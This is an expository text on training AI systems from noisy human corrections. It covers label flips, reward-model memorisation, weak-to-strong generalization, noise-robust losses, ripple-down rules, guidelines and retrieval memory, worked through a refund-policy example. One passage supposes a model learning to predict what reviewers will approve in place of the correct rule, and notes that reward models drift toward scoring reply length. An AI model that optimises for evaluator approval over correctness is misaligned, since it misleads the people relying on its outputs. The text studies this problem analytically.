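Once the drafting model has the booking record and a form that can use it, it can express the rule that reviewers apply, but it may also be able to express their mistakes. A learner that can treat every booking differently can reproduce each wrong click, and one with enough features can learn an outdated rule as easily as the current one.

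### Slips and an outdated handbook

Suppose reviewers have corrected 1,000 drafts, 700 of them for guests whose host cancelled. The reviewers know that guests get a full refund if the host cancelled and half if they cancelled themselves, but they click the wrong button in 20% of cases, at random. One learner can base its decisions only on who cancelled. About 560 of the 700 labels for host cancellations favour a full refund, so it learns to give one in all of those cases. In the same way, it learns to give half refunds to guests who cancelled themselves. It gets every new case right, even though it disagrees with about a fifth of the reviewers' labels.

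Another learner copies the label of the most similar corrected booking. It reproduces all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and gets 20% of new cases wrong because one in five of the labels it copies is wrong. More corrections would not change this error rate. Copying the majority label among the five most similar bookings would cut it to about 6%, for the same reason that a majority vote of five reviewers is more accurate than one reviewer.

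Now suppose the reviewers apply their handbook without error, but the handbook is out of date and allows only a half refund if the host cancels less than a day before arrival. These late cancellations make up 20% of all cases, so as many labels are wrong as before. The table adds a learner that can use both who cancelled and how late they cancelled, but cannot treat bookings individually.

| What the learner can use | Slips: labels contradicted | Slips: errors on new cases | Old handbook: labels contradicted | Old handbook: errors on new cases |
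|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who cancelled | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Who cancelled and how late | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The most similar booking | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The learner with both features averages out the slips but learns the outdated exception perfectly. The simplest learner avoids the exception only because it cannot represent it. The labels don't show whether the exception is outdated, because reviewers would supply the same ones if the company really did pay half for late cancellations. In that case, the simplest learner would be the one that gets a fifth of new cases wrong.

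### How flips weaken the signal

Random slips have a predictable effect. Let p be the probability that evaluators prefer reply A when nobody slips, and ε the probability that a slip reverses the recorded answer. The observed probability is then

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

which we can rearrange as

observed p − ½ = (1 − 2ε) · (p − ½)

When 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), a 90% preference for reply A shrinks to 74%. Reply A stays ahead for any ε below 0.5, but at ε = 0.2 the Bradley–Terry gap between the replies falls from 2.2 to 1.0. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information about which reply is preferred. As with votes, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. Compared with no flips, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

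All this depends on ε being the same for every case. With the old handbook, the error rate is zero for most cases and 100% for late cancellations, where 1 − 2ε is −1 and every preference is reversed. The average error rate is also 20%, so applying the formula to the average would wrongly predict that no preferences are reversed.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most methods for noisy labels assume a uniform error rate within each class, but preference data often violate this assumption because evaluators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

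### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks can behave like the learner that copies individual bookings. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), the best-known demonstration, replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones. The networks still fit the training labels perfectly, with the same training settings. The paper also varied the share of labels it replaced. As that share approached 100%, the error on new images in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, approached 90%, the error rate of guessing.

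These same kinds of network do well on new images when the labels are correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is puzzling. If the networks were effectively limited to simple rules, they should have failed to fit random labels. They did fit them, so limited capacity cannot explain why they generalise from correct labels.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

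Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0% and 50% of the preferences used to train two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved once 16.3% of preferences were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The larger model was therefore more robust, but the models also differed in architecture and earlier training, so size may not be the reason.

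Accuracy fell only slightly at first, by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since uniform flips shrink the gaps without changing the order, though Wu treats it as a failure of the usual tests. In practice, however, the flips did damage the order. When Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies, the benefit of picking shrank as flips increased, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained without flips, so the test measures departure from that model rather than from people's opinions.

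Even with half the labels flipped, the reward model's scores were not random. They correlated more strongly with reply length than the clean model's scores did (0.39 compared with 0.16, although the two figures use different kinds of correlation). When the labels carry no information, a reward model can apparently end up scoring replies by whatever is easiest to measure.

Wu also flipped 30% of the pairs selectively. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clearest ones left it largely intact. Wu explains this by saying that much of the learning comes from close calls. This explanation seems incomplete, because standard training makes a bigger adjustment when the recorded winner looks clearly worse than when the two replies look alike.

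Errors need not be so harmful just because they fall on close pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and drew up to 300,000 noisy comparisons from them with the Bradley–Terry formula. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs, but the better reply in each pair was still more likely to win, whereas in Wu's selective test every chosen pair had the wrong winner.

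Aouad and colleagues found that, with and without noise, the best reward they could obtain grew roughly as a + b · √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises the reward about three quarters as much as doubling them from 600 to 1,200. When the models chose the best of several replies, the curve explained about 99% of the variation for clean labels and 95% to 96% for noisy ones. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward. The curve had the same form for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, only on clean labels.

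Percentages of "noise" are hard to compare across experiments. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of their seven-level grades with arbitrary ones, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary reward model fell to chance with 50% noise. But *PaTaRM* flipped the labels, whereas an arbitrary grade still favours the right reply almost half the time. Replacing half the grades with arbitrary ones is therefore closer to flipping 20% or 25% of the labels.

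Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes, though they did not vary the noise. In *WorldPM*, they trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question site StackExchange, using readers' votes as preferences. Larger models were better at spotting deliberate errors and, on more of the tests, at recognising correct answers, but they were no better at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers, while larger models became more neutral about style. If so, the larger models failed to improve on these tests partly because they had stopped sharing the evaluators' bias.

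### What reward models memorise

One way to measure memorisation is to compare the probability a reward model gives the preferred reply when a pair is in its training data with the probability it gives when the pair is left out. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model 25 times on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that each pair was present 20 times and absent five times. If the probability is 0.9 when the pair is present and 0.4 when it is absent, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.5.

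In two datasets of conversations, the models memorised many pairs in which people strongly preferred one reply. Extra training on those pairs widened score gaps that already favoured the preferred reply, and hardly improved performance on unseen pairs. The models also learned to recognise which language model had written a reply, and memorised the cases where people preferred a reply from a model that was usually less popular. They predicted that longer replies would win and memorised the exceptions.

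Some of these exceptions must be wrong clicks, but others are good corrections. If a reviewer prefers a one-word answer because the guest asked a yes-or-no question, the company wants the model to learn when short answers are better rather than memorise that one case. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model and reached the same conclusions, so somewhat more capacity did not solve the problem. They measured associations, so they could not establish which property of a pair caused the model to memorise it.

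### Weak supervisors and strong students

In these experiments, researchers created the errors or inferred them from the data. A less capable evaluator makes more systematic errors, and the question is whether a more capable learner will copy them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by letting a small language model stand in for the evaluator. They trained the small model, or supervisor, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find out what it could achieve, which they called the ceiling. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

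PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor's answers would score zero.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
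| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT replies | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained to reproduce their supervisors' labels. But the gain was smallest in training a reward model, the task closest to ordinary correction. The researchers concluded that learning from human feedback might work poorly for systems more capable than people unless the methods improved.

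The students did copy some errors. When the gap in size between student and supervisor was large, performance on the reward task often rose at first and then fell. The fall came well before the student had seen all the examples once, so the student was learning general patterns in the supervisor's labels rather than memorising them through repetition. But on the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to imitate them.

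Later researchers have kept the set-up. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, uses the same three models and the same measure. Researchers have also changed what the supervisor passes to the student. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that transfer only the change a weak model underwent during training. One compares the weak model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and uses the ratio as a reward for the strong model. This should keep the weak model's older tendencies out of the student, but not any mistakes the weak model acquired during that training.

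Large gains in such experiments can come partly from access to correct answers. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a weaker model's revised solutions helped raise Qwen3-8B's average score by 12.3 points. This is not a clean replication of the 2023 result, because the weaker model wrote its revisions using critiques that included the correct answers, and standard reinforcement learning without the revisions came within 1.8 points of the same score.

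### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem about how much a student improves on its supervisor. Measure all errors and disagreements as average squared differences. Under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

In the refund example, suppose the correct score for a full-refund reply is 8 if the host cancelled and 2 if the guest did. The supervisor is swayed by tone, and scores the reply too high for polite guests and too low for angry ones. The four combinations of who cancelled and the guest's tone are equally common. Each student fits the supervisor's scores as closely as it can with the features it has.

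| | Correct score | Supervisor | Student that knows who cancelled | Student that knows the tone | Student that knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host cancelled, polite guest | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Host cancelled, angry guest | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Guest cancelled, polite | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Guest cancelled, angry | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *Average squared error* | – | 5 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| *Disagreement with supervisor* | – | – | 4 | 4 | 0 |

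The student given data on who cancelled has to give polite and angry guests the same score, so the supervisor's errors partly offset each other. Its error is 5 − 4 = 1, exactly what the theorem allows. Measuring the disagreement of 4 doesn't require the correct scores, so a developer who was sure the theorem's conditions held would know the size of the gain in advance.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem in which each set of scores is a point and errors are squared distances. The student moves to the reachable point nearest to the supervisor. If the set of reachable points is convex and includes the correct scores, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct scores meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the correct scores is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

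The student that is given only the tone also disagrees with the supervisor by 4, but its error is 13 instead of 1 because it cannot represent the correct scores. Disagreement means improvement only if the student can represent the correct scores but not the supervisor's errors.

The student with both features satisfies all the theorem's conditions. It can represent the correct scores, but it reproduces the supervisor's scores exactly. Their disagreement is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain, and the student makes none. A student with enough capacity to imitate every error will therefore improve on its supervisor only if something other than limited capacity keeps it from imitating them all.

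Real training breaks two further conditions of the theorem. The first is that the student is trained with squared loss. The second is that any mixture of two functions the student can express is also one it can express, which holds if developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not if they train all of it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and relaxes the second condition by considering mixtures of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

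The student must also find the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels, over all cases. With a limited number of labels, Charikar and colleagues have to add error terms that shrink only with the fourth root of that number, so halving the terms takes 16 times as many labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, naive training would produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. A student that stops training early has not found the best fit, which may therefore be an advantage.

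*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that students can improve on their supervisors even when both can represent exactly the same functions. In one of the situations it covers, this gain exists only while the number of labels from the weak supervisor stays within certain limits. In another, the student has to be large enough, and more weak labels then help. General advice to collect more or fewer labels from a weak evaluator would therefore be wrong in one of these situations.

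### Which errors each remedy removes

Developers who suspect wrong labels can stop training earlier, change the training objective or check some of the labels.

| Remedy | Random slips | A shared error with a simple pattern | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | helps if the learner picks up the rule first | helps only if the learner picks up the error later than the rule | a way of deciding when to stop |
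| Noise-robust loss | corrects for them on average | no help | the flip rate |
| Audit with trusted labels | finds them one at a time | can reveal the pattern | a judge who does not share the error |

Early stopping suits reward models that memorise individual labels on repeated passes. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed during a second pass over the same data. The team switched to one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, followed by training on about 350,000 better ones. Early stopping may not help when the evaluator's labels follow an outdated rule with a simple pattern, because the learner may pick up that rule as quickly as the correct one.

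Choosing when to stop training is also difficult without correct labels. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when students did best on correct labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when they did best on the supervisor's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for the regression problems it studies, brief training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

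Noise-robust losses build the flip rate into training. If L(A) is the usual penalty when the label says A is better, and L(B) the penalty when it says B is better, one corrected penalty for a recorded preference for A is

[(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the penalty the correct label would have given. At 20% flips, the weights on the two penalties are 1.33 and −0.33. At 40%, they are 3 and −2, so each label has a large and erratic effect, and the method needs far more data. Label smoothing is a gentler alternative. It trains the model towards a probability such as 0.8 instead of 1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap on every pair.

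*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several such methods after flipping 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels. Tests like this create errors that a single flip rate can describe. In the old handbook example, a loss function set for a 20% flip rate would treat the labels for late cancellations as no more doubtful than any others, so a learner that can use lateness would still learn the wrong refund.

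Burns and colleagues tried an objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the smaller students, the objective did slightly worse than ordinary training. It can remove systematic errors, but only if the student already tends towards the right answer.

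A model can also overrule the labels directly. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20% to 25% of human preferences that a model disputed in two datasets. Training on the altered labels gave better results on both, so the reversals presumably corrected more errors than they introduced. But Verhoeven and colleagues' findings suggest that a reward model will tend to dispute a preference for a short reply whether or not the evaluator had a good reason for it, so reversing every disputed label would remove valid exceptions along with mistakes.

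Checking a sample against trusted labels avoids this, but a small sample may not reveal a rare fault. If an outdated rule affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but it will include only two on average, which is too few to make the pattern obvious. Once someone recognises the pattern, the company can correct every matching label at once.

The auditor should judge the case afresh. Wu had 50 people choose between two replies, then sometimes presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Asking reviewers to justify their recorded answers would therefore miss many wrong clicks, at least if they don't see both replies again, as in this experiment.

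Trusted labels can also show which evaluators to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that supervisors with the same average error can differ in how useful they are to a student, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The paper also constructs two situations that can't be told apart without correct labels, even though training on a particular supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. The number of trusted labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many comparisons between them remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. These results cover linear learners, so they apply to a fully trained network only by analogy.

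### When the learner already has the concept

A language model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about refunds. If the model already represents the distinction between host and guest cancellations, the corrections only have to teach it to use that distinction, which takes far fewer labels than learning it from scratch.

Suppose the model gives even odds to two rules, one based on who cancelled and one based on the guest's tone, and reviewers mislabel 20% of cases. Each label on a case where the rules differ multiplies the odds of the rule it matches by 4. After ten such labels, eight of them correct, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1, in favour of the right rule. The two wrong labels have little effect because the model is choosing between rules and doesn't have to fit every label.

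The models' existing knowledge probably explains some of the robustness in recent experiments. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reward labels corrupted, but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. Llama models fitted corrupted labels nearly as fast as correct ones and also deteriorated at 50%. If each problem had only two possible answers, models could not tolerate 70% corruption, because the wrong answer would be rewarded most of the time. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and a model that already tends towards the right one will seldom produce the particular wrong answer that a corrupted label rewards.

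Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining may have made their results look too good. Their student models had read text by people who could do the tasks well, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The students may also have had no ready-made concept of how a smaller model errs. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, including human mistakes, which would make a human supervisor easier to imitate.

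In the refund example, a model might learn either to "apply the current rule" or to "predict what our reviewers will approve", and pretraining has made the second as easy to select as the first. The two differ only on late cancellations, where reviewers always follow the old handbook. If the model allows for a 20% error rate in the labels, ten labels on late cancellations multiply the odds in favour of predicting the reviewers by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

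## Where a correction is stored and when it is applied again

When the company notices that its handbook is out of date, it has to remove the old refund rule from its drafting system. Deleting a sentence is enough if the rule is in the system's instructions, but if the model learned it from thousands of labels, nobody can identify which part of the model to change. Where a system stores a correction also affects which later cases the correction is applied to.

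For example, a guest cancels because a wildfire has forced the authorities to evacuate her destination. The draft offers her half her money back, the usual refund for cancellations. A reviewer changes this to a full refund because the company gives one when there is an evacuation order. The company could store this new correction in any of four places.

| Place | What the system keeps | What triggers it later | What else may change | How to inspect and withdraw it |
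|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | small changes to a very large number of weights | any input, to a varying degree | replies on any subject | test the model's behaviour; retrain it or restore an older version |
| Rule with an exception | "guest cancelled: half refund, except after an evacuation order" | the condition is true | other cases that meet the same condition | read the rule; add an exception that cancels it |
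| Written guideline | a sentence in the instructions for every reply | the model treats the sentence as relevant | replies in which the model misapplies the sentence or a neighbouring one | read the sentence; delete it |
| Retrieved memory | the guest's message, the draft and the reviewer's change | a new message resembles the old one | similar-looking cases that need a different answer | read the record and the log of its use; delete it |

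### How far the exception should reach

Wherever the company stores the exception, it can make it too narrow or too wide. The narrow version below covers only wildfire evacuations in the town from the corrected case. The wide one covers every guest who cancels because of a fire, flood or storm. The right one covers guests who cancel because the authorities have ordered an evacuation of the area they were going to visit.

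| New case | Correct refund | Too narrow | Too wide | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another guest, same town and same wildfire | full | full | full | full |
| A different town, evacuated because of a flood | full | **half** | full | full |
| A storm forecast, no evacuation order | half | half | **full** | half |
| Smoke from a distant fire, no evacuation order | half | half | **full** | half |
| The guest is ill | half | half | half | half |

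The wide version may be worse than no correction. Suppose that, of every 1,000 guests who cancel, one has to because of an evacuation order and ten cancel because of bad weather without an order. The system then makes one mistake per 1,000 cancellations without the exception and ten with the wide exception.

As with the booking record, the right version works only if the system receives the fact it depends on, in this case whether an order was in force.

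In practice, systems also apply exceptions too broadly. For example, the system that answered questions about cancer trials reused a rule on a related group of questions.

### Ripple-down rules

In the 1980s, pathologists and engineers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney struggled to maintain an expert system that used hand-written rules to add comments to patients' blood-test reports. Compton and Jansen, who worked on the problem, argued in a 1990 paper that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion. According to the summary in UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, they thought experts instead justify the conclusion, in a way that depends on the context. Their method, ripple-down rules, therefore asks experts for a justification only when the system gets a case wrong, and only for what makes that case different.

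In the refund example, the rules might grow like this:

- Rule 1: if the guest cancelled, offer half. (Stored case: a guest who fell ill.)
  - Rule 2, an exception to rule 1: if the authorities had ordered an evacuation, offer the full amount. (Stored case: the wildfire.)
    - Rule 3, an exception to rule 2: if the guest booked after the order, offer half. (Stored case: a guest who booked a room in an evacuated town and then cancelled.)

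When the reviewer corrected the wildfire case, the system showed her how it differed from the case stored with rule 1, which had given the wrong answer. The guests were going to different towns for different lengths of time, and only one town was under an evacuation order. She picked the evacuation order, and the system attached rule 2 to rule 1 as an exception. Rule 3 was added the same way. For each new case, the system starts at the top, follows the exceptions whose conditions are true, and gives the answer of the last true rule it reaches.

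A new exception can change the answer only in cases that the rule above it used to decide. Rule 3 cannot affect guests who are ill, because they never get past rule 1. Compton and Jansen, quoted in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), describe a further safeguard. After every change, the system reruns all the cases that once required a change, which they call "cornerstone cases", to check that their answers are still right.

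However, these checks protect only the stored cases. If the reviewer had picked the length of the stay instead of the evacuation order, rule 2 would still have separated the wildfire case from the illness case, and the checks would have passed. But the rule would have given full refunds to everyone who cancelled a stay of that length.

Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, tested how much the choice of feature matters on three datasets (chess, thyroid tests, and noughts and crosses). They replaced the human expert with a machine-learned set of rules that picked the features, and varied how much of its knowledge it could use. When this simulated expert picked at least one relevant feature where it could, the finished system made about as many errors on new cases as one built by machine learning. When it picked features at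 random, the system did worse. The simulated experts had learned from the whole dataset, including the test cases, so the absolute error rates are probably too low. The comparison between informed and random choices is more useful, since both kinds of expert went through the same checks.

They also retested the systems on earlier cases, which each system had either answered correctly at the time or received a new rule for. Errors were always much less common on these cases than on new ones, but some did occur. A correction stored as a rule can therefore cause errors on cases the system used to get right.

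### Two thousand rules in a hospital laboratory

The first large system built this way, PEIRS, added comments to reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it went into routine use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, so about nine tenths of them came from corrections made during ordinary work. A trainee pathologist, not a programmer, added these rules. A pathologist checked the comments, which appeared on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 or so daily reports. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system could not exchange cases with it, not because the rules had become unmanageable.

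The same account describes a later set of rules that grew to 3,000 over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule, which fits the median of a minute or two that the company selling the software reports. Adding a rule is quick because a pathologist who objects to a comment has already noticed the feature that makes it wrong. Richards adds that the time per rule did not increase as the system grew, whereas in traditional expert systems it did.

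These are good maintenance results, but they measure how little time experts needed to add rules, not how many of the resulting comments were right. The hours also leave out the time pathologists spent checking reports, and nobody would have noticed the errors without those checks. Compton also owns a small share of the company.

Better evidence that such rules carry over to new data comes from an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules did about as well as a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from all over India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* attributes this to the experts' understanding of what an address should look like, whereas the learning methods were statistical. But the rules also used dictionaries that the experts could update, which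 may explain some of the advantage.

In the purest form of the method, a reviewer withdraws a rule by adding an exception that always applies and cancels the rule's answer, rather than by deleting or editing the rule. If the company stopped giving full refunds after evacuations, the reviewer would add such an exception to rule 2. This keeps a readable history of every decision, but an old decision can accumulate many exceptions.

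### Guidelines that experts revise

A rule needs a condition that a program can test, such as the date of an evacuation order. Many distinctions are hard to put in that form. For instance, whether a tutor is giving a hint or giving away the answer depends on the conversation. A written guideline can describe such a distinction in ordinary language, and a language model can then judge how it applies.

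*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how to improve a guideline of this kind. Two experts in mathematics teaching had written a codebook that defined 29 things a tutor might be doing, with examples of each. Language models used it to label what tutors had said in online lessons. The experts then spent six months labelling more lessons, discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook. He, Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the first version with much less of the experts' time.

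To find the cases worth asking about, they had six models from different companies label 6,595 remarks by tutors, and measured disagreement by

D = −(sum of p_c · log2 p_c) / log2 6

where p_c is the share of the models that chose label c. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. If three choose one label, two another and one a third, D is 0.56.

The researchers chose 12 labels with different levels of disagreement and picked ten remarks for each, favouring those that involved rival labels not yet covered. The experts labelled these 120 remarks and wrote down their reasons, without seeing the models' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. In a second version of the experiment, the experts answered questions about the difficult distinctions, and in a third, they edited changes that the model had proposed by itself.

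The six models tested each codebook by applying it to 4,032 other remarks. Accuracy below is the share of the models' combined labels that matched the experts' agreed labels. Ranges cover several variants.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 53.1% | none |
| Model's changes, edited by experts | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
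| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | about 300 hours, for the whole project |

Results did not improve when the model rewrote every entry by itself, so better wording alone does not explain the gains. The model had the cases on which models disagreed but no information about how the experts would decide them. Editing the model's proposals also added little, perhaps because a plausible definition of a borderline case is easy to approve.

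He and colleagues describe the result as shortening months of work to days, which overstates it. The experts had already finished the six-month project when they gave their labels and reasons, so the three hours include only the time they took to pass on what they had learned. They also did the labelling task last, after practising on the other two. The comparison with the experts' final version would have been fairer if the model had rewritten that version too, since the experts had not written it with language models in mind.

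The results show which form of expert input was most useful for a guideline, at least for one project and two experts. The gain also extended to the easier labels. The F1 score rose from 0.295 to 0.568 on the ten labels with the most disagreement, and from 0.660 to 0.727 on the ten with the least. The starting score of 0.660 on the low-disagreement labels suggests that looking for disagreement misses some errors, as it did with crowdworkers.

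Changing one entry in a guideline can affect how a model applies the others. When the experts edited 12 entries and left the rest unchanged, accuracy was slightly lower than with the first version. In the question-and-answer version, accuracy was 58.0% when the model could revise only the 12 entries the questions were about, and 60.5% when it could also revise other entries mentioned in the questions and answers. Likewise, if the company adds a sentence about evacuations, it should reread the sentence that says guests who cancel get half and add an "unless" clause for evacuations.

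### Training the correction into the weights

Guidelines take up space in the model's input, and the model has to apply them each time. Training changes the model's behavior so that it doesn't need a reminder, but it can also affect replies that have nothing to do with the correction.

The size of that risk depends on the training method. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways on the same conversations between users and older chatbots. Their own method, which learns from the user's next message, slightly raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval and left the score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the chatbots' replies, lowered IFEval from 81.9 to 73.2 and MMLU-Pro from 58.1 to 51.2. Many of those replies came from weaker models, and users had expressed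 dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce replies that users had complained about.

Selecting the conversations also mattered. The main experiments used only the 3% or so of the original conversations that showed signs of feedback. When trained on a random sample of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter model still gained slightly on IFEval (from 83.9 to 84.5), but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell by 0.6 points instead of rising. Jin and colleagues found a larger effect from filtering out poor rewrites. With filtering, training on users' complaints improved results on real users' requests by about 23 points, compared with only 2.5 without it. It is better to remove bad corrections before training because they are mixed with thousands of others in the weights, whereas people can see and delete a bad correction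 in a guideline later.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model forgets earlier corrections as it learns new ones. They trained one model on 1,500 exchanges with simulated users and introduced three preferences, one every 500 exchanges. The model kept following the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had chosen preferences that a single reply could satisfy together.

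In a separate experiment, a simulated user who had wanted short, casual summaries began to want the opposite after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed its style. So a correction stored in the weights can be undone, but only by supplying new corrections against it, whereas deleting a sentence from a guideline takes effect with the next reply.

The same set-up allowed a rare direct comparison between storing a user's preferences in a model's weights, through training, and storing them in its instructions. The simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model with a full description of the user's preferences in its instructions.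 Training may have picked up details that the description left out. But the same model played the user and judged the summaries, so the trained model may partly have adapted to that judge's tendencies.

### Retrieving similar cases

A memory system stores the corrected case itself. For each new message, it usually computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and retrieves the stored cases with the most similar embeddings. The model then receives those cases along with the message. This method requires neither training nor a written general rule.

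The weakness is that similar messages may need different answers. Suppose similarity to the wildfire case ranges from 0 to 1, and three new messages get these invented scores:

- "There is a fire near the town and we'd rather not come" scores 0.90, and should get half.
- "Police have cleared our whole street because of the flood" scores 0.72, and should get a full refund.
- "My daughter is ill and we can't travel" scores 0.55, and should get half.

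If the system retrieves every case with a similarity score above 0.8, it retrieves the wildfire correction for the wrong guest but not for the family in the flood. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 retrieves it for both. No threshold retrieves it for the family alone, because the system measures how similar the messages are, while the refund depends on the evacuation order.

One remedy is to store the reason with the case. The record would then contain the condition "only if an evacuation order was in force", and after retrieval the model would have to confirm that there was such an order before using the record. Zhou and colleagues gave their coding agents rules with a stated scope, which work on a similar principle.

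When a stored correction has no effect, developers can check the log to see whether the system retrieved it. If it did not, the search has to improve. If it did and the model still repeated the mistake, the correction may need clearer wording.

Even a correct and relevant note helps little if the model has not learned to apply such notes. Jin and colleagues add descriptions of users' preferences to a model's input. They tested these descriptions on 100 users, whose last five conversations they had held back. A judge compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones.

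| Model | Wins on personal fit, no description | Wins on personal fit, with description |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained on replies rewritten without the user's complaint | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained on replies rewritten with the complaint | 54.6% | 62.5% |

The description added about 2 points for the first two models and 8 for the third. Training on complaints seems to have taught the third model how to use information about a user. The judge wrote its own description from the same past conversations, so its scores may favour models that received one. The description also slightly lowered the third model's win rate on following instructions, from 45.5% to 44.5%.

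### One person, one company or everybody

A correction's content does not always show whom or what it should apply to. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks a model to rewrite an email in a formal tone. She might want this for that email or for all her work emails, or the request might only reflect her mood that day. Kleine Buening and colleagues intend the model to become more formal when this user needs help with work emails. But in a model trained on everybody's conversations, her request would also affect other users, as would a user's request for a vegan recipe.

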